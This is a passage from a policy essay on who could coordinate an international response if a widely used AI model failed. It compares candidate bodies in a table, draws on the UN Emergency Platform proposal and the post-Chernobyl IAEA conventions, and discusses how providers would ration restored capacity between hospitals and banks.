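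CrowdStrike and Microsoft led the technical repair because they knew what was wrong, and national cybersecurity agencies passed on their instructions. No international body directed the response, and none was really needed, since every organisation could repair its own computers without taking anything from the others. An AI outage could be harder to handle without one, because if a large model fails and its users all turn to the same few alternatives, they will compete for the same computing power.

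| Candidate | What it could do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Find the fault, repair it, and restore customers in a chosen order | Public authority; it may also want to play down the failure |
| National cybersecurity agencies | Pass on technical instructions within hours, through contacts they already have | Authority over foreign providers; much say when the cause is not an attack |
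| The FSB | Bring together central banks and financial regulators | Any role outside finance, and any power to give orders |
| The World Health Organization | Reach health ministries in nearly every country | Knowledge of AI systems and power over their suppliers |
| The UN Secretary-General | Call together governments and companies from every sector | Technical staff, and agreement from the large powers on a role |

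In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "Emergency Platform", a set of procedures agreed in advance for bringing together governments, companies and UN agencies during a shock that affects many countries and sectors. His examples of such shocks included serious disruption in cyberspace. The platform would not be a permanent body. Governments have been wary of giving a Secretary-General more authority in a crisis, and the platform would also need technical help from elsewhere.

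Nuclear safety offers a more modest model. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on quickly notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping each other respond. The IAEA receives the notices, passes them on and matches offers of help with requests. Each country still directs its own response. An AI equivalent could begin as an office with a few dozen staff, a phone line staffed day and night, and a tested list of contacts at companies, cybersecurity agencies, health ministries and central banks.

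Such an office could establish within hours that hospitals in six countries had lost the same model, which no single ministry would know, but it could not decide who gets the spare capacity. If the provider can restore only half its customers on the first day, it has to choose between emergency wards and banks' payment checks, and perhaps between countries. Today the provider would probably follow its contracts, which put customers who paid for priority first. Governments could agree on a different order and require providers to write it into their contracts. They would have to do this before a failure, while each government still has some reason to accept a rule that might put its own banks second.
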